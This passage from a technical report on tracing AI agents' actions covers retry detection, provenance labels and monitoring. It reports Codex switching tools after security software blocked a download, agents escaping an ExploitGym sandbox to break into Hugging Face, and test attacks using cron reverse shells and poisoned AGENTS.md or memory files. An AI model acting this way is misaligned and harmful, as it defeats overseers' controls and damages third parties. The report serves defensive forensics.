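If a webhook delivers 20 tickets at once and the agent takes 60 actions, the fan-out looks like 60, but the average is three per ticket. Batching can also happen inside a run. Zhu and colleagues explain that when a user sends a message while the agent is working, the model receives it together with the next tool result. The second request then has no separate start in the log, so a simple count includes its actions under the first request.

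Messages from the harness cause the opposite error. The OpenClaw sessions used in *TraceDance* (2026) averaged 22.2 tool calls and 10.7 inputs labelled as coming from the user. Users wrote only 3.3 of those inputs, and the harness generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled "heartbeat" messages. Counting every input as an event gives about two actions per event, while counting only the users' messages gives about seven. The log needs to record where each input came from, because a heartbeat can start actions too.

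Long sessions inflate the count if the investigator treats a whole session as one run. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the top 1% of sessions had at least 1,438 tool calls each, while the top 1% of requests had at least 113. Some sessions stayed open for more than eight days. Dividing a session into requests corrects the count but can hide the cause of an action, since text the agent read on Monday may still influence what it does on Thursday.

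Sampling can make a pipeline look like an agent. If a tracing system keeps or discards whole traces, the counts in the surviving traces are correct, although a 10% sample will probably omit the one run with 31 actions. If the system decides separately for each span, the counts are wrong. If it keeps half of all spans at random, for example, the pipeline's four calls appear as anything from zero to four, with a mean of two and a standard deviation of one. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is then 0.5, close to the agent's 0.64, even though the pipeline did the same thing every time. All the actions in a chain of four would survive only one time in 16. A company that wants to measure fan-out should therefore keep every tool call's name, time and run identifier, which take up little space without the prompts and results.

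## Repeated attempts after a tool fails

An agent takes some actions only because an earlier one failed, as with the corrected firewall request for ticket 4812. How each attempt follows the last can help show whether a model chose that attempt.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a tool's failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. The model may then repeat the tool call, change its arguments, try another tool, or stop and answer the user. If it tries again, the logs contain the failure, a model call and the new attempt.

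The right response to a failed call depends on the error. If a service is briefly unavailable, repeating the same request a moment later may work. An edit that failed because a required field was empty needs a value for that field. If the service refuses permission, the agent should stop and tell the user rather than repeat or change the call.

### Three patterns in the logs

These invented traces show software retrying on a timer, an agent repeating a failed call, and an agent changing its call:

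```
TIMER
11:00:00  fetch report 77              error 503
11:00:01  fetch report 77              error 503
11:00:03  fetch report 77              error 503
11:00:07  fetch report 77              success

STUCK AGENT
11:00:00  search query=""              error: query is empty
11:00:03  model reply                  6,000 input tokens
11:00:04  search query=""              error: query is empty
11:00:08  model reply                  6,150 input tokens
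11:00:09  search query=""              error: query is empty

CHANGING AGENT
11:00:00  edit config.yml old=""       error: old is empty
11:00:04  model reply                  6,000 input tokens
11:00:05  edit config.yml old="prt"    error: text not found
11:00:09  model reply                  6,220 input tokens
11:00:10  bash sed -i 's/80/81/' config.yml    success
```

| Feature | Timer | Stuck agent | Changing agent |
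|---|---|---|---|
| Successive commands | Identical | Identical or nearly so | Same target, different arguments or tool |
| Gap between attempts | Set by a rule, sometimes with a random delay | Varies with the model's response time | Varies with the model's response time |
| Model call between attempts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change of tool | No | No | Sometimes |
| Input tokens per model request | No requests | Rise by similar amounts | Rise by varying amounts |

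The model call is the most useful of these features, because a timer can also run inside an agent's harness. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a retry rule for coding agents that allows three attempts, with a one-second wait before the first automatic retry and a two-second wait before the second. Process lineage would connect all three attempts to the agent, even though the model requested only the first. The two kinds of retry can be nested. If a model requests a call three times and a software library tries each request three times, the harness logs three attempts and the remote service may log nine.

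An investigator can attribute a retry to the model only if a reply from the model contains the request for the new attempt. A model call between attempts isn't enough, because ordinary code can also cause the repetition. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) identified 68 cases of agent software with loops that had no effective limit. In one of them, a `while` loop in the program LiteRAG asks a model for a plan until the program can parse the reply.

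A stuck agent can use many tokens because the harness resends the history with each request. At the rates in the stuck agent's trace, 20 requests would use 148,500 input tokens and make no progress. Successful work also lengthens the history, however, so token growth is weak evidence by itself that an agent is stuck. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that each coding agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. But on tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were slightly longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6, so much of the overall difference may come from harder tasks.

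Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, a set of tests for personal-assistant agents, give two simple measures of repetition. Loop intensity is the longest run of calls to one tool divided by the total number of calls. Redundancy is

1 − (number of distinct calls) / (total number of calls),

where two calls are the same only if both the tool and the arguments match. For ticket 4812, loop intensity is 2/4 and redundancy is zero. Four identical searches would score 1 and 0.75.

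Loop intensity doesn't work for an agent whose only tool is a shell. Every call has the name `bash`, so the score is always 1, even if the agent never runs the same command twice. For such agents, the investigator should compare the commands instead. Across the 17 models that Long and colleagues tested, those with higher loop intensity tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.58). This is a comparison between models, so it does not establish that a particular repetitive run will fail.

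### AgentSight's stuck research agent

Zheng and colleagues used AgentSight to record a research agent they had built with CrewAI, a framework for assembling agents, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent called a web search tool with the wrong arguments and received an error. It then kept sending the same call, and the model received the same error each time.

AgentSight's monitors flagged unusual resource use in the trace of API calls and passed the trace to the second model. That model identified the persistent tool error as the cause and described a "try-fail-re-reason" loop. The case shows that this pattern can be detected from recorded traffic without relying on the agent's own code. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many attempts the agent made, how long it ran or how many tokens it used, so the case can't be used to determine when a monitor should raise an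 alert.

### How often agents repeat or change a call

Agents also get stuck in everyday use. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied about 42,900 runs of coding agents at Meta. Their language-model classifier, which had to be correct in at least 80% of the cases it flagged, found loops in 5.2% of the runs and, in 14.0%, tool-call failures that the agent did not correct. Loops were more common with Claude Opus 4.5 (3.6%) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.2%), so switching to a more capable model may not remove them.

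Other measurements are much higher because they count any repetition. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for three or more consecutive shell calls that ran the same test command. It found them in 28 of 33 coding tasks with one model and 108 of 111 with another, and the longest series had 56 calls. The paper calls these retries, but programmers normally rerun tests after each edit. The measure covers only shell calls, so an agent may have edited the code with another tool between test runs without interrupting the series.

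The harness's design also affects how often an agent repeats a call. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash made at least one identical repeated call in 30% to 45% of tasks when it planned one step at a time. When it planned the whole sequence first, it did so in 1.9% of tasks on one set of questions and 5.9% on another.

Studies disagree about what agents do immediately after an error. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 6,617 errors in scientific tasks in *SciAgentGym*. The median model changed its next action after only 32.9% of errors. These changes seldom succeeded, with a median success rate of 6.6% when models tried new arguments with the same tool and 15.3% when they tried a new tool or strategy.

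Woo and colleagues found much less repetition after temporary failures, when repeating the call was correct. Five of the six open models they tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. The remaining cases include models that gave up, so they aren't all changes of method. The tasks and errors also differed between the two studies. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), command-line coding agents responded to at least one error before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed runs.

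These results don't support a single expected rate of repetition, but they show that agents normally either repeat a failed attempt or try something different. A company would need to set its alert levels from its own agents' records.

### Codex tries to download Python

In June 2026 the security company Sophos examined a week of records from its protection software on Windows computers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* includes a sequence in which OpenAI's Codex tried to download and run an installer for Python 3.14.6:

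| Time | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | `certutil.exe -urlcache -split -f`, with an address on python.org | Blocked |
| 06:47:36 | The same command and address, with a different output path | Blocked |
| 06:57:44 | Several more variations with `certutil` | Blocked |
| 06:57:47 | `bitsadmin.exe /transfer`, with the same address | Blocked |

Both programs come with Windows. `certutil` manages security certificates and `bitsadmin` manages background file transfers, but either can download a file, so attackers often use them to avoid bringing their own tools. Here the target was harmless, since python.org is Python's official source.

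Comparing the text of the commands would not be enough to group these attempts, and the web address they share is a better guide. If each command saves to a different path, the first two share five of their seven distinct words, a similarity of 0.71. The `bitsadmin` command shares only the address with the `certutil` command before it, which is one of 13 distinct words, a similarity of 0.08.

### A detector for the three patterns

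The following detector groups attempts that have the same apparent goal, then checks what happened between each attempt and the next.

```
LIMIT = 15 minutes

same_goal(A, B) = A and B have the same tool and arguments,
                  or share a distinctive target
                  (web address, file, host, account)

for each failed attempt A not already in a group:
    group = [A]
    for each later attempt B in the same session:
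        if B began more than LIMIT after the group's
           last attempt: stop
        if same_goal(A, B):
            add B to group
            if B succeeded: stop

    for each pair X, Y of neighbouring attempts in group:
        reply = a model reply that came after X failed and
                before Y began, and that requests Y
        same  = X and Y have the same tool and arguments

        if the model records are missing:  step = unknown
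        else if reply exists and same:     step = agent repeats
        else if reply exists:              step = agent changes
        else if same:                      step = program repeats
        else:                              step = unknown

    if group has only one attempt:         no retry
    else if any step is unknown:           undecided
    else if all steps are program repeats: timer
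    else if two agent repeats in a row:    stuck agent
    else if any step is agent changes:     changing agent
    else:                                  undecided
```

For ticket 4812, the failed firewall request and the later successful one share the customer's address. Response `r-3` came between them and requested the second. The group name changed between the requests, so the result is "changing agent". The earlier `grep` for the same address succeeded, so it doesn't start a group.

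An agent that repeats an attempt twice in a row has made three identical attempts. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for mistaken agent behavior, also uses the third repetition, on the grounds that people have usually tried something else by then. JetBrains' *What Is an AI Agent Loop?*, a guide from a programming-tool company, suggests computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each call's inputs and treating more than two matches in a run as a sign of a loop.

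That simpler rule would also flag an agent that keeps checking whether a long build has finished. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a guard that also compares results, and stops the run if the same tool, arguments and result recur. This helps avoid flagging repeated tests, since an edit usually changes their outcome, but the comparison should ignore details such as running times. The guard switches on when OpenClaw retries after condensing the conversation. This timing makes sense because the shorter history may no longer contain the failed attempts. Woo and colleagues cite experiments in which very small models repeated a failed call most often after the harness had removed it from the history.

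The detector also depends on correct records of failure. Long and colleagues search tool results for error words, which could mistake an email containing the word "failed" for a failed call. *EmailBench* (2026) avoids this by using the structured part of the response, and a harness that fills in OpenTelemetry's `error.type` gives the detector a similar field. Some failures produce no error. One of the deliberate faults in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) lets a call succeed but changes a number in the result by 20% to 60%, so the detector would not start a group there.

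An action can also succeed when the harness records an error, for example if the connection drops before the service's response arrives. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that simply retried after unclear errors often repeated actions that had already succeeded. The remote service's audit log would then contain two successes where the harness logged one failure and one success. The paper suggests idempotency keys, identifiers that let a service recognise a repeated request and not carry it out twice. If the service logs these keys, an investigator can also use them to group attempts at the same action.

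### Running the detector on the Codex sequence

If all the attempts came from one session, the detector groups them because they have the same python.org address. The longest gap is 10 minutes and 8 seconds, so a five-minute limit would have split the group in two. Every listed step changes the arguments or the program, and the final step changes the program. The detector still returns "undecided" because the published sequence contains no model calls.

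Sophos identifies Codex as the source of the commands, but how each one came about is unclear. The first two attempts are about one second apart, which leaves little time for the error to reach the model and a new reply to come back. The model may have requested both commands in one reply, or written a script that tried one path and then another. In either case, it would not have chosen the second command after seeing the first fail. The three-second gap before `bitsadmin` fits a model call better, but a script could produce it too.

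To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need:

- the model's replies, with their times and tool calls;
- the error text that Codex received after each block;
- the number of input tokens in each request;
- the session identifier, process numbers and exact end times;
- the full text and times of the additional `certutil` variations;
- any message from the user during the ten-minute gap.

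The last item matters because the user may have told Codex to try again or suggested another program. If there were a model reply between each pair of attempts, and each reply contained a request for the next command, the result would be "changing agent".

### Changing method as a sign of a human intruder

Security analysts have long treated a change of method after a block as a sign that a person is at the keyboard. Sophos says this behavior separates an active attacker from a simple script, but adds that harmless agents now do it "routinely". The Codex sequence shows that a switch from `certutil` to `bitsadmin` doesn't have to come from a human intruder. It doesn't establish how often harmless agents make such switches, and Sophos publishes no count. Studies of how agents respond to errors make it plausible that the behavior is common, although they didn't test what agents do when security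 software blocks a download.

A change of method is not conclusive evidence, because a programmer can write a script that tries a second download tool when the first fails. It is even weaker evidence on a computer with a coding agent. Process lineage and model traffic can link the commands to the agent, but they don't rule out an attack, because an intruder could be directing the agent.

Codex may not have had permission to keep trying, even though the target was harmless. A user may have asked for Python while the company's security policy prohibited this way of downloading it. Woo and colleagues treat denied permission as an error that should make an agent stop and tell the user. If the error message made clear that the download was blocked, Codex should have done that after the first attempt. Sophos argues that some rules should keep blocking risky actions whether a person or an agent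 performs them. That seems right for this download method because attackers use it so often.

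## Actions that run later through schedulers and webhooks

Cron runs the hourly check for ticket 4812 long after the agent has finished, whereas an agent retries a failed call while its harness is still running. To trace the 10:00 run to the ticket, an investigator first needs to know what type of item the agent left on the server.

### Four forms of later execution

The simplest form of delayed action is a saved script. The model wrote the commands in `check_4812.sh` at 09:14:48, and every later run repeats them without calling a model, so searching the model traffic from around 10:00 finds nothing.

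A scheduled job can also call a model again each time it runs. OpenClaw has its own scheduler, which runs in the gateway, the program that hosts the agent. A job can start a new agent turn in a session named `cron:` plus the job's identifier, according to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*. If the support agent had used such a job, it might have saved a request like "check whether 203.0.113.40 can connect", and the model would choose the commands again every hour. The investigator has to link an action from one of these runs to both the response that created the job and the response that chose the command. The scheduler also accepts plain commands and scripts, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*, so the investigator has to check the type of job before assuming that a model took part.

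A webhook restarts an agent when something happens in another system. Claude Code's cloud tasks can start on a schedule, on a web request to the task's own address, or on a GitHub event such as a new pull request. Anthropic starts a separate session for each event, so two updates to one pull request produce two sessions. The prompt may have been saved months before the run, and a task triggered by new pull requests runs whenever somebody opens one.

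An agent can also change a file that a later session reads. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes how OpenClaw loads its instruction and memory files into the model's context at the start of each session and lets the model edit them. An edited file can change what the model does in the next session, even though the file doesn't run anything itself. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tests attacks that use such files in two stages. One task plants text in files such as `AGENTS.md` or `MEMORY.md`, and a separate task then starts with the altered files. In one version, the instruction to save the text comes from `HEARTBEAT.md`, which OpenClaw acts on when a wake-up call arrives, so neither the instruction nor the resulting edit appears in a user's chat message.

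### Records of the creation and the later run

| Mechanism | Record of the creation | Record of the later run |
|---|---|---|
| cron | Write to the schedule file; `crontab` process below the harness | cron's log, with user and command; process below cron |
| Windows startup folder | New file in the folder | Process that Windows starts at the next sign-in |
| macOS LaunchAgent | New settings file in `~/Library/LaunchAgents`; `launchctl` command | Process below `launchd` |
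| Kubernetes CronJob | Audit entry with the agent's account | Audit entries with the controllers' accounts |
| Cloud scheduler | Audit entry for the new schedule, with the agent's credential | Audit entries with the schedule's own role |
| Webhook registration | Audit log of the service that will send the events | Sender's delivery history; receiver's web log |
| OpenClaw job | Job definition in OpenClaw's database | Run history and a task record |
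| Claude Code cloud task | The task's settings; the session in which a user asked for it | Run history, with a full session for each run |
| Instruction or memory file | Write to the file | File opened at the start of a session; its text in a model request |

The application's records can be incomplete or misleading. OpenClaw deletes a one-time job after it succeeds unless the user asks to keep it, so the job's definition may be gone by the time an investigator looks. Claude Code's history marks a run as successful if the session ended without a reported failure, even if Claude could not do the work. The run's commits and Slack messages appear under the user's name. Claude Code's cloud tasks leave no process on the user's machine, whereas its local scheduled tasks run there while the desktop app is open.

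For the 10:00 check, lineage traces the script back to cron but not to the agent. AgentSight combines lineage with timing and matching arguments, but its longest time window is half a second, and cron started the script 45 minutes and 12 seconds after the agent installed it. A window that long would include about 540 unrelated events, even at the low rate of 0.2 a second.

An investigator can still work backwards from the script. The cron log contains the script's name, and the operating system's file records may show that a process descended from the harness wrote it. The model's reply at 09:14 contains the same file name. This works only if the recorder kept the file write, and it is harder if someone has since renamed or edited the script.

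### How AgentLoupe passes on a label

AgentLoupe, the monitor that Bao and colleagues published in autumn 2026, does this tracing as events happen. It attaches a number, called a label here, to whatever the agent touches:

1. As in AgentSight, a probe copies the agent's request to the model. A program in the kernel recognises the prompt by keywords near the start of the message and gives a new label to the thread that sent it.
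2. When a labelled process starts another process, the child takes the label.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label against the file's inode, the kernel's record of the file. The inode stays the same if someone renames the file.
4. A process that later opens or executes the file takes the label.
5. When a labelled process opens a connection or sends data, AgentLoupe stores the label against the socket, the kernel's record of that end of the connection. A process that receives data through a labelled socket takes the label too.

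For ticket 4812, with an invented label, the records might be:

```
09:14:00  harness sends the ticket to the model   harness  41
09:14:48  harness starts bash                     bash     41
09:14:48  bash writes check_4812.sh               file     41
09:14:48  crontab writes the schedule             file     41
09:15:00  cron opens the new schedule             cron     41
10:00:00  cron starts bash                        bash     41
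10:00:00  bash opens check_4812.sh                bash     41
10:00:01  the script tests port 5432              socket   41
```

An investigator who finds the connection at 10:00:01 can search for label 41 and get the ticket, without comparing times or text.

AgentLoupe assigns a new label when an independent prompt arrives and records a link from it to the old one. If it only spread existing labels, an agent that read a few old files would soon mix all their histories. A session that opens a file with label 41 and then receives a user's question might continue under label 57, with a link from 57 to 41. AgentLoupe also blocks older labels from replacing newer ones and labels from crossing between sessions, but it logs each blocked transfer so the connection isn't lost.

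A label can cover more than one response. In Bao and colleagues' cron test, one label covered five exchanges with the model. The investigator still has to find which reply asked for the script, but within one run, searching for the script's name is usually enough.

### The cron and AGENTS.md tests

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, the agent followed a request to write `payload.sh` and an hourly cron entry that ran it. The script opened a reverse shell, which connects to an attacker's computer and takes commands from it. In the test, the shell connected back to the same machine. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries. The script file still had its label when the scheduler ran it, and the new shell and its connection inherited that label, so the trace linked the user's request to the network connection.

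In the second attack, one session wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md` telling the agent to answer an ordinary question by running a shell command that printed "hacked". A later session read the file, received an ordinary question and ran the command. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries over five model exchanges, under two labels. The file linked the two labels, so an investigator could trace the second session back to the one that had planted the text.

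A language model then reviewed each trace and gave both attacks a threat level of 5, the highest mentioned in the paper, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. These scores are weak evidence because neither test included a harmless counterpart, such as a cron job that a user wanted.

The overhead figures come from five runs of each of three Claude Code tasks:

| Task | Time without and with AgentLoupe | Overhead | Overhead with label-passing off |
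|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.14 s, 174.65 s | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s, 108.40 s | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| Compiling | 23.00 s, 24.78 s | 7.7% | −0.1% |

Passing the labels on causes most of the slowdown. It added only 1.8 seconds to the compilation, but that was a larger share of the running time than in any other task, probably because a compiler opens and writes so many files. A busy build server might therefore slow down more than a support agent's machine.

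### Labels that spread too far or disappear

A process receives a file's label when it opens the file, even if it never uses the contents. If a nightly backup opens `check_4812.sh`, the backup process receives label 41 and may pass it to the archive it writes. Bao and colleagues call this risk dependency explosion and let users set expiry times and exclude noisy files.

cron is an awkward case. It is one long-lived process that starts every scheduled job on the server. Under the published rules, once cron has taken label 41 from the new schedule, it could pass the label to jobs that have nothing to do with the ticket. If two tickets each led to a cron entry, one script could even run under the other ticket's label, and the right label would survive only in the record of a blocked transfer. The published test used one malicious job, so it doesn't settle how often this happens.

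Labels can also be lost. *Agent-Warden* passes marks through files in a similar way but doesn't record prompts, so a mark can be traced to an agent but not to a request. In its test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated monitoring script then read it. The mark followed the file in all 120 runs. However, a mark is lost when the computer restarts or when the kernel runs short of memory and discards its copy of the file's inode. AgentLoupe's labels are also in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably clear them unless another program had saved them. Losing labels at a restart is a serious weakness for tracking startup folders and LaunchAgents, which are meant to run things again after a restart. *Agent-Warden* suggests storing the marks on disk with the file or in an outside database, which would add some overhead.

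Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often a label spreads wrongly or goes missing. They argue that AgentSight could not have made the link in either attack, but they leave it to future work to run both tools on such cases in the same environment. The argument is convincing for cron even without a test, because the script runs outside the agent's process tree.

Memory files need finer labels than an inode can hold, because a file such as `MEMORY.md` may contain text from dozens of sessions and a label on the whole file can't show where each line came from. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to each memory entry so that it persists across sessions. A model may also condense its memory before saving it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the part of a text that triggers an action can survive this step while its malicious wording and its source disappear. The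 paper proposes that the memory software store the source, trust level and history of changes outside the text.

Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested labels on memory with their own benchmark in *Ghost in the Agent*. In one scenario, an agent stores a confidential forecast on the first day and uses it in a report on the fourth. Their program, NeuroTaint, saves the label with the stored text and recovers it when the agent retrieves the text. It found 28 of the 30 cases in which information crossed sessions or agents. FIDES, an earlier system whose labels last for only one run, found five. NeuroTaint also raised a false alarm in all 14 cases where the later output shared a topic with the untrusted text but didn't come from it. It works from the agent's log, so it needs a complete record of memory reads and writes and would not have detected actions run by cron.

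### Claude Code, a public tunnel and LaunchAgents

In July 2026 Elastic's security software raised a series of alerts on a developer's Mac that had Claude Code installed. Elastic reconstructed this sequence:

| Date | Alert | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Malicious file | VPN and tunnel programs appeared |
| 21 July | Suspicious Python Script Execution and Network Connection | A shell ran a script that called an analytics service |
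| 22 July | GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution (a spike) | Coding agents started many more processes |
| 23 July | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain | A shell under Claude Code logged in to a web application and fetched spending figures |
| 23 July | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service | `cloudflared` contacted Cloudflare's tunnel service |
| 23 July | Persistence via GenAI Tool | Shells under Claude Code installed LaunchAgents |
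| 23 July | Malicious file | `ngrok`, another tunnel program, ran under a shell and later under `launchd` |

The 23 July rows follow the stages in Elastic's account, which gives no clock times for them. A tunnel program connects from the laptop to a public relay, so anyone with the relay's address can reach a service on the laptop without a change to the firewall. One LaunchAgent was a watchdog set to run every 60 seconds, so a few commands from one session lead to 1,440 runs a day.

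Process lineage connects the installation to Claude Code, but the lineage of the later `ngrok` process ends at `launchd`. One of the LaunchAgents had `ngrok` in its name and is the likely cause. Confirming that would require the LaunchAgent's settings file and a record of what `launchd` started. The published evidence also doesn't include the model's replies, so it can't link any of these commands to a particular response.

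Elastic gives two explanations for the activity and doesn't choose between them. The harmless one is that a developer was using Claude Code to remotely manage a dashboard on the laptop. Consistent with this, the LaunchAgents had matching names for a server, its tunnels and the watchdog, and the session tested the dashboard's own login page through the public address. The other explanation is that someone was exposing the laptop to the internet and keeping it exposed. The session sent a username and password to an address on a free tunnel service and kept trying the login page until it responded, much as malware checks in with its operator. Some sessions in the period also used a Claude Code option that skips permission prompts.

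The commands contained the Russian word for "check", which is weak evidence because many developers write Russian. The user's prompts, the identity of the dashboard account's owner, and the company's rules on tunnels would be much better evidence. Even if the developer meant no harm, they may not have had permission to publish the service. Elastic recommends keeping such alerts at high severity regardless of the parent process.

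A possible fourth-form event also occurred on 21 July, when the `cat` utility wrote to `MEMORY.md` in Claude Code's project folder. Elastic thinks the agent may have been updating its own notes through a shell, and doesn't connect the write to what happened two days later.

In its week of Windows records, Sophos found that Cursor had run a PowerShell script from a temporary folder. The script tried to put a file called `Launch-EZConvert-ConsoleOnly.vbs` into the startup folder, but Sophos' software blocked the write. The name suggests a launcher for a file-conversion program, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents and could not confirm this.

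A startup file is easier to trace to an agent when it is created than when it runs. Cursor was still above PowerShell in the process tree when this file was created, but after the next sign-in the file would have run with no agent above it. A recorder that copies every new startup file, LaunchAgent and cron entry, and logs which process wrote it, would save much of the later tracing. It would also have kept the file's contents, which Sophos lacked.

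### Labels for cloud schedulers and webhooks

AgentLoupe's labels exist in one machine's kernel, so they aren't sent with requests to a cloud service. The closest substitute is a tag, a short piece of text that many cloud services let customers attach to a resource. Suppose the support agent had created its hourly check as a cloud schedule in its fourth tool call. The harness could tag the schedule `agent-run = s-4812.t-4`, using the same identifier as the session name in the audit log. Some services accept tags only on groups of schedules, so the harness can put the identifier in the schedule's name instead.

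The tag stays on the schedule, while the later run has its own role and its own log entries. An investigator who starts from one of those entries must first work out which schedule caused it, then look up the tag. To avoid the extra step, the developer can have each run carry the identifier:

- A cloud scheduler can pass fixed input to the program it starts. If that input contains `s-4812.t-4`, the program can use it in the session name when it requests credentials, and its later API calls will show it.
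- A Kubernetes CronJob contains a template for the jobs it creates. Kubernetes copies labels from the template to each job, and they appear in the audit log if the cluster records request bodies.
- A webhook registration includes the address that will receive the events. If the harness adds the identifier to that address, every delivery contains it, and the receiving program can log it beside the new session's identifier.

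Claude Code's cloud tasks already provide part of the link between a webhook event and the agent's later actions. When a program starts a task by web request, the reply contains the new session's identifier. A monitoring system that logs this reply next to the alert that prompted the request can match the alert to the session. The request can also include free text, such as the identifier of the run that set up the automation.

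The harness, not the model, should write the tag, as with session names. Tags also go out of date. If an engineer changes the schedule's command in November, a tag from October still points to ticket 4812, so the investigator needs the audit entries for the schedule's creation and for any later edits.

Companies probably wouldn't maintain such tags reliably. Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, studied an organisation that didn't use the standard owner tags at all. They note that the log entry for a new resource often names only a role session or an automated pipeline as the creator. Their system traces a pipeline to the commit or ticket behind it, and then to people. On 100 AWS resources it reached 92.1% recall and 86.6% precision, weighted by how closely each person was tied to the resource. A general-purpose agent without the system's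 preparation reached 54.8% recall and 77.4% precision. The test measured only how well each system identified the people responsible for a resource, and an engineer can be responsible for a schedule that a model created.

No published test appears to follow a label from a model's response through a cloud scheduler or webhook to the action that runs later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, reports that no benchmark in its catalogue evaluates the complete chain of origin.

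## Recognising an agent whose model calls cannot be seen

A harness can put tags and session names only on its own agent's work. Suppose that an outsider's agent, running on the outsider's computers, reaches the reporting database through the port opened for ticket 4812. The company has none of the prompts, replies or tool calls. It does have the database's log, which might contain these invented entries:

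```
10:02:19  connect from 203.0.113.40      success
10:02:31  read table users               error: no such table
10:02:44  list tables                    success
10:02:58  read table customers           error: permission denied
10:03:09  list own permissions           success
10:03:21  read table customer_summary    success
```

After each error, the next request is for the information that was missing. An agent might well behave like this, but so could a person, or a script written to list the tables whenever a read fails. Without model records, the detector for retry patterns would return "undecided".

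Process lineage on the company's server ends at the database program that accepted the connection. There is also no known inbound event from which to count the fan-out.

Malware that queries a model from the infected computer is an exception, because the victim's network records could show requests to a model provider. A 2026 report by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes two such programs from 2025. LAMEHUG requested attack commands from a language model as it ran, and PROMPTFLUX used Google's Gemini API to rewrite its own code every hour.

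A defender who cannot see the model calls has to rely on behavior: the pace of the actions, the variety of attempts, parallel sessions with one goal, and changes of method after a failure. Hugging Face, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), lists similar features of the intrusion it suffered in July 2026. It says agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace failed ones much faster, and that they produce much more evidence.

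### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

While OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, the agents escaped their isolated test environment. They took over someone else's sandbox (a computer set up for running untrusted code) and used it as a base for breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

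Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says the company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry. Correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. According to the security vendor Anzenna, each signal was ambiguous by itself, and the signals came from several places, including live monitoring of running programs and the company's central security logs. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each of the early probes fell below the thresholds for escalation. Correlation helps because an odd login or an unfamiliar process may happen harmlessly every day, but several such events on connected machines within an hour are much rarer.

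The system found the pattern but didn't mark the alert as urgent, so it never reached the staff on call. Both Anzenna and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describe this failure. Anzenna points out that Hugging Face doesn't say when the alert fired, so we don't know how long the failure delayed the response. The delay can't have been more than about two and a half days, because the agents entered the production systems on Saturday 11 July and Hugging Face cut their access on Monday 13 July. The company has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

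The alert identified an intrusion, but the same correlation could have detected a human intruder. In its disclosure, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but said it did not yet know which model the system used.

### How long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents

OpenAI recognised the intrusion later than Hugging Face did, even though it had the model records that Hugging Face lacked. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep (a search for open network services) inside the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July another alert followed the failure of an internal server that supplied software packages. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server, took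 it offline, and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, through a credential that appeared in both companies' records, and announced it the next day. Willison recounts that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked because they were used in the attack.

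### Where the 17,613 actions came from

Hugging Face described the intrusion step by step on 27 July in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of reconstructed actions for each day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the sandbox; setting up remote control |
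| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Movement into the Kubernetes clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, persistence and cleanup |

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these add up to 17,613 actions, which Hugging Face rounds to about 17,600 and groups into roughly 6,280 clusters.

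This record includes agent logs recovered from the outside sandbox as well as Hugging Face's own telemetry, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article by a security vendor. The agents didn't enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July, so nearly all of the 4,914 actions on the first two days, 28% of the total, probably came from the recovered logs. Without those logs, a defender would have had at most the other 12,699 actions, and probably far fewer, because a command run on the outside sandbox leaves a trace at Hugging Face only if it contacts Hugging Face.

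The record also contained text written by the agents, which SANS describes as "agent monologues" mixed in with the events. Such commentary is much better evidence of a language model than timing is. Hugging Face was right to attribute the attack to an agent system, but it had an unusually full record, so the case doesn't show that the effects alone would have been enough to identify an agent.

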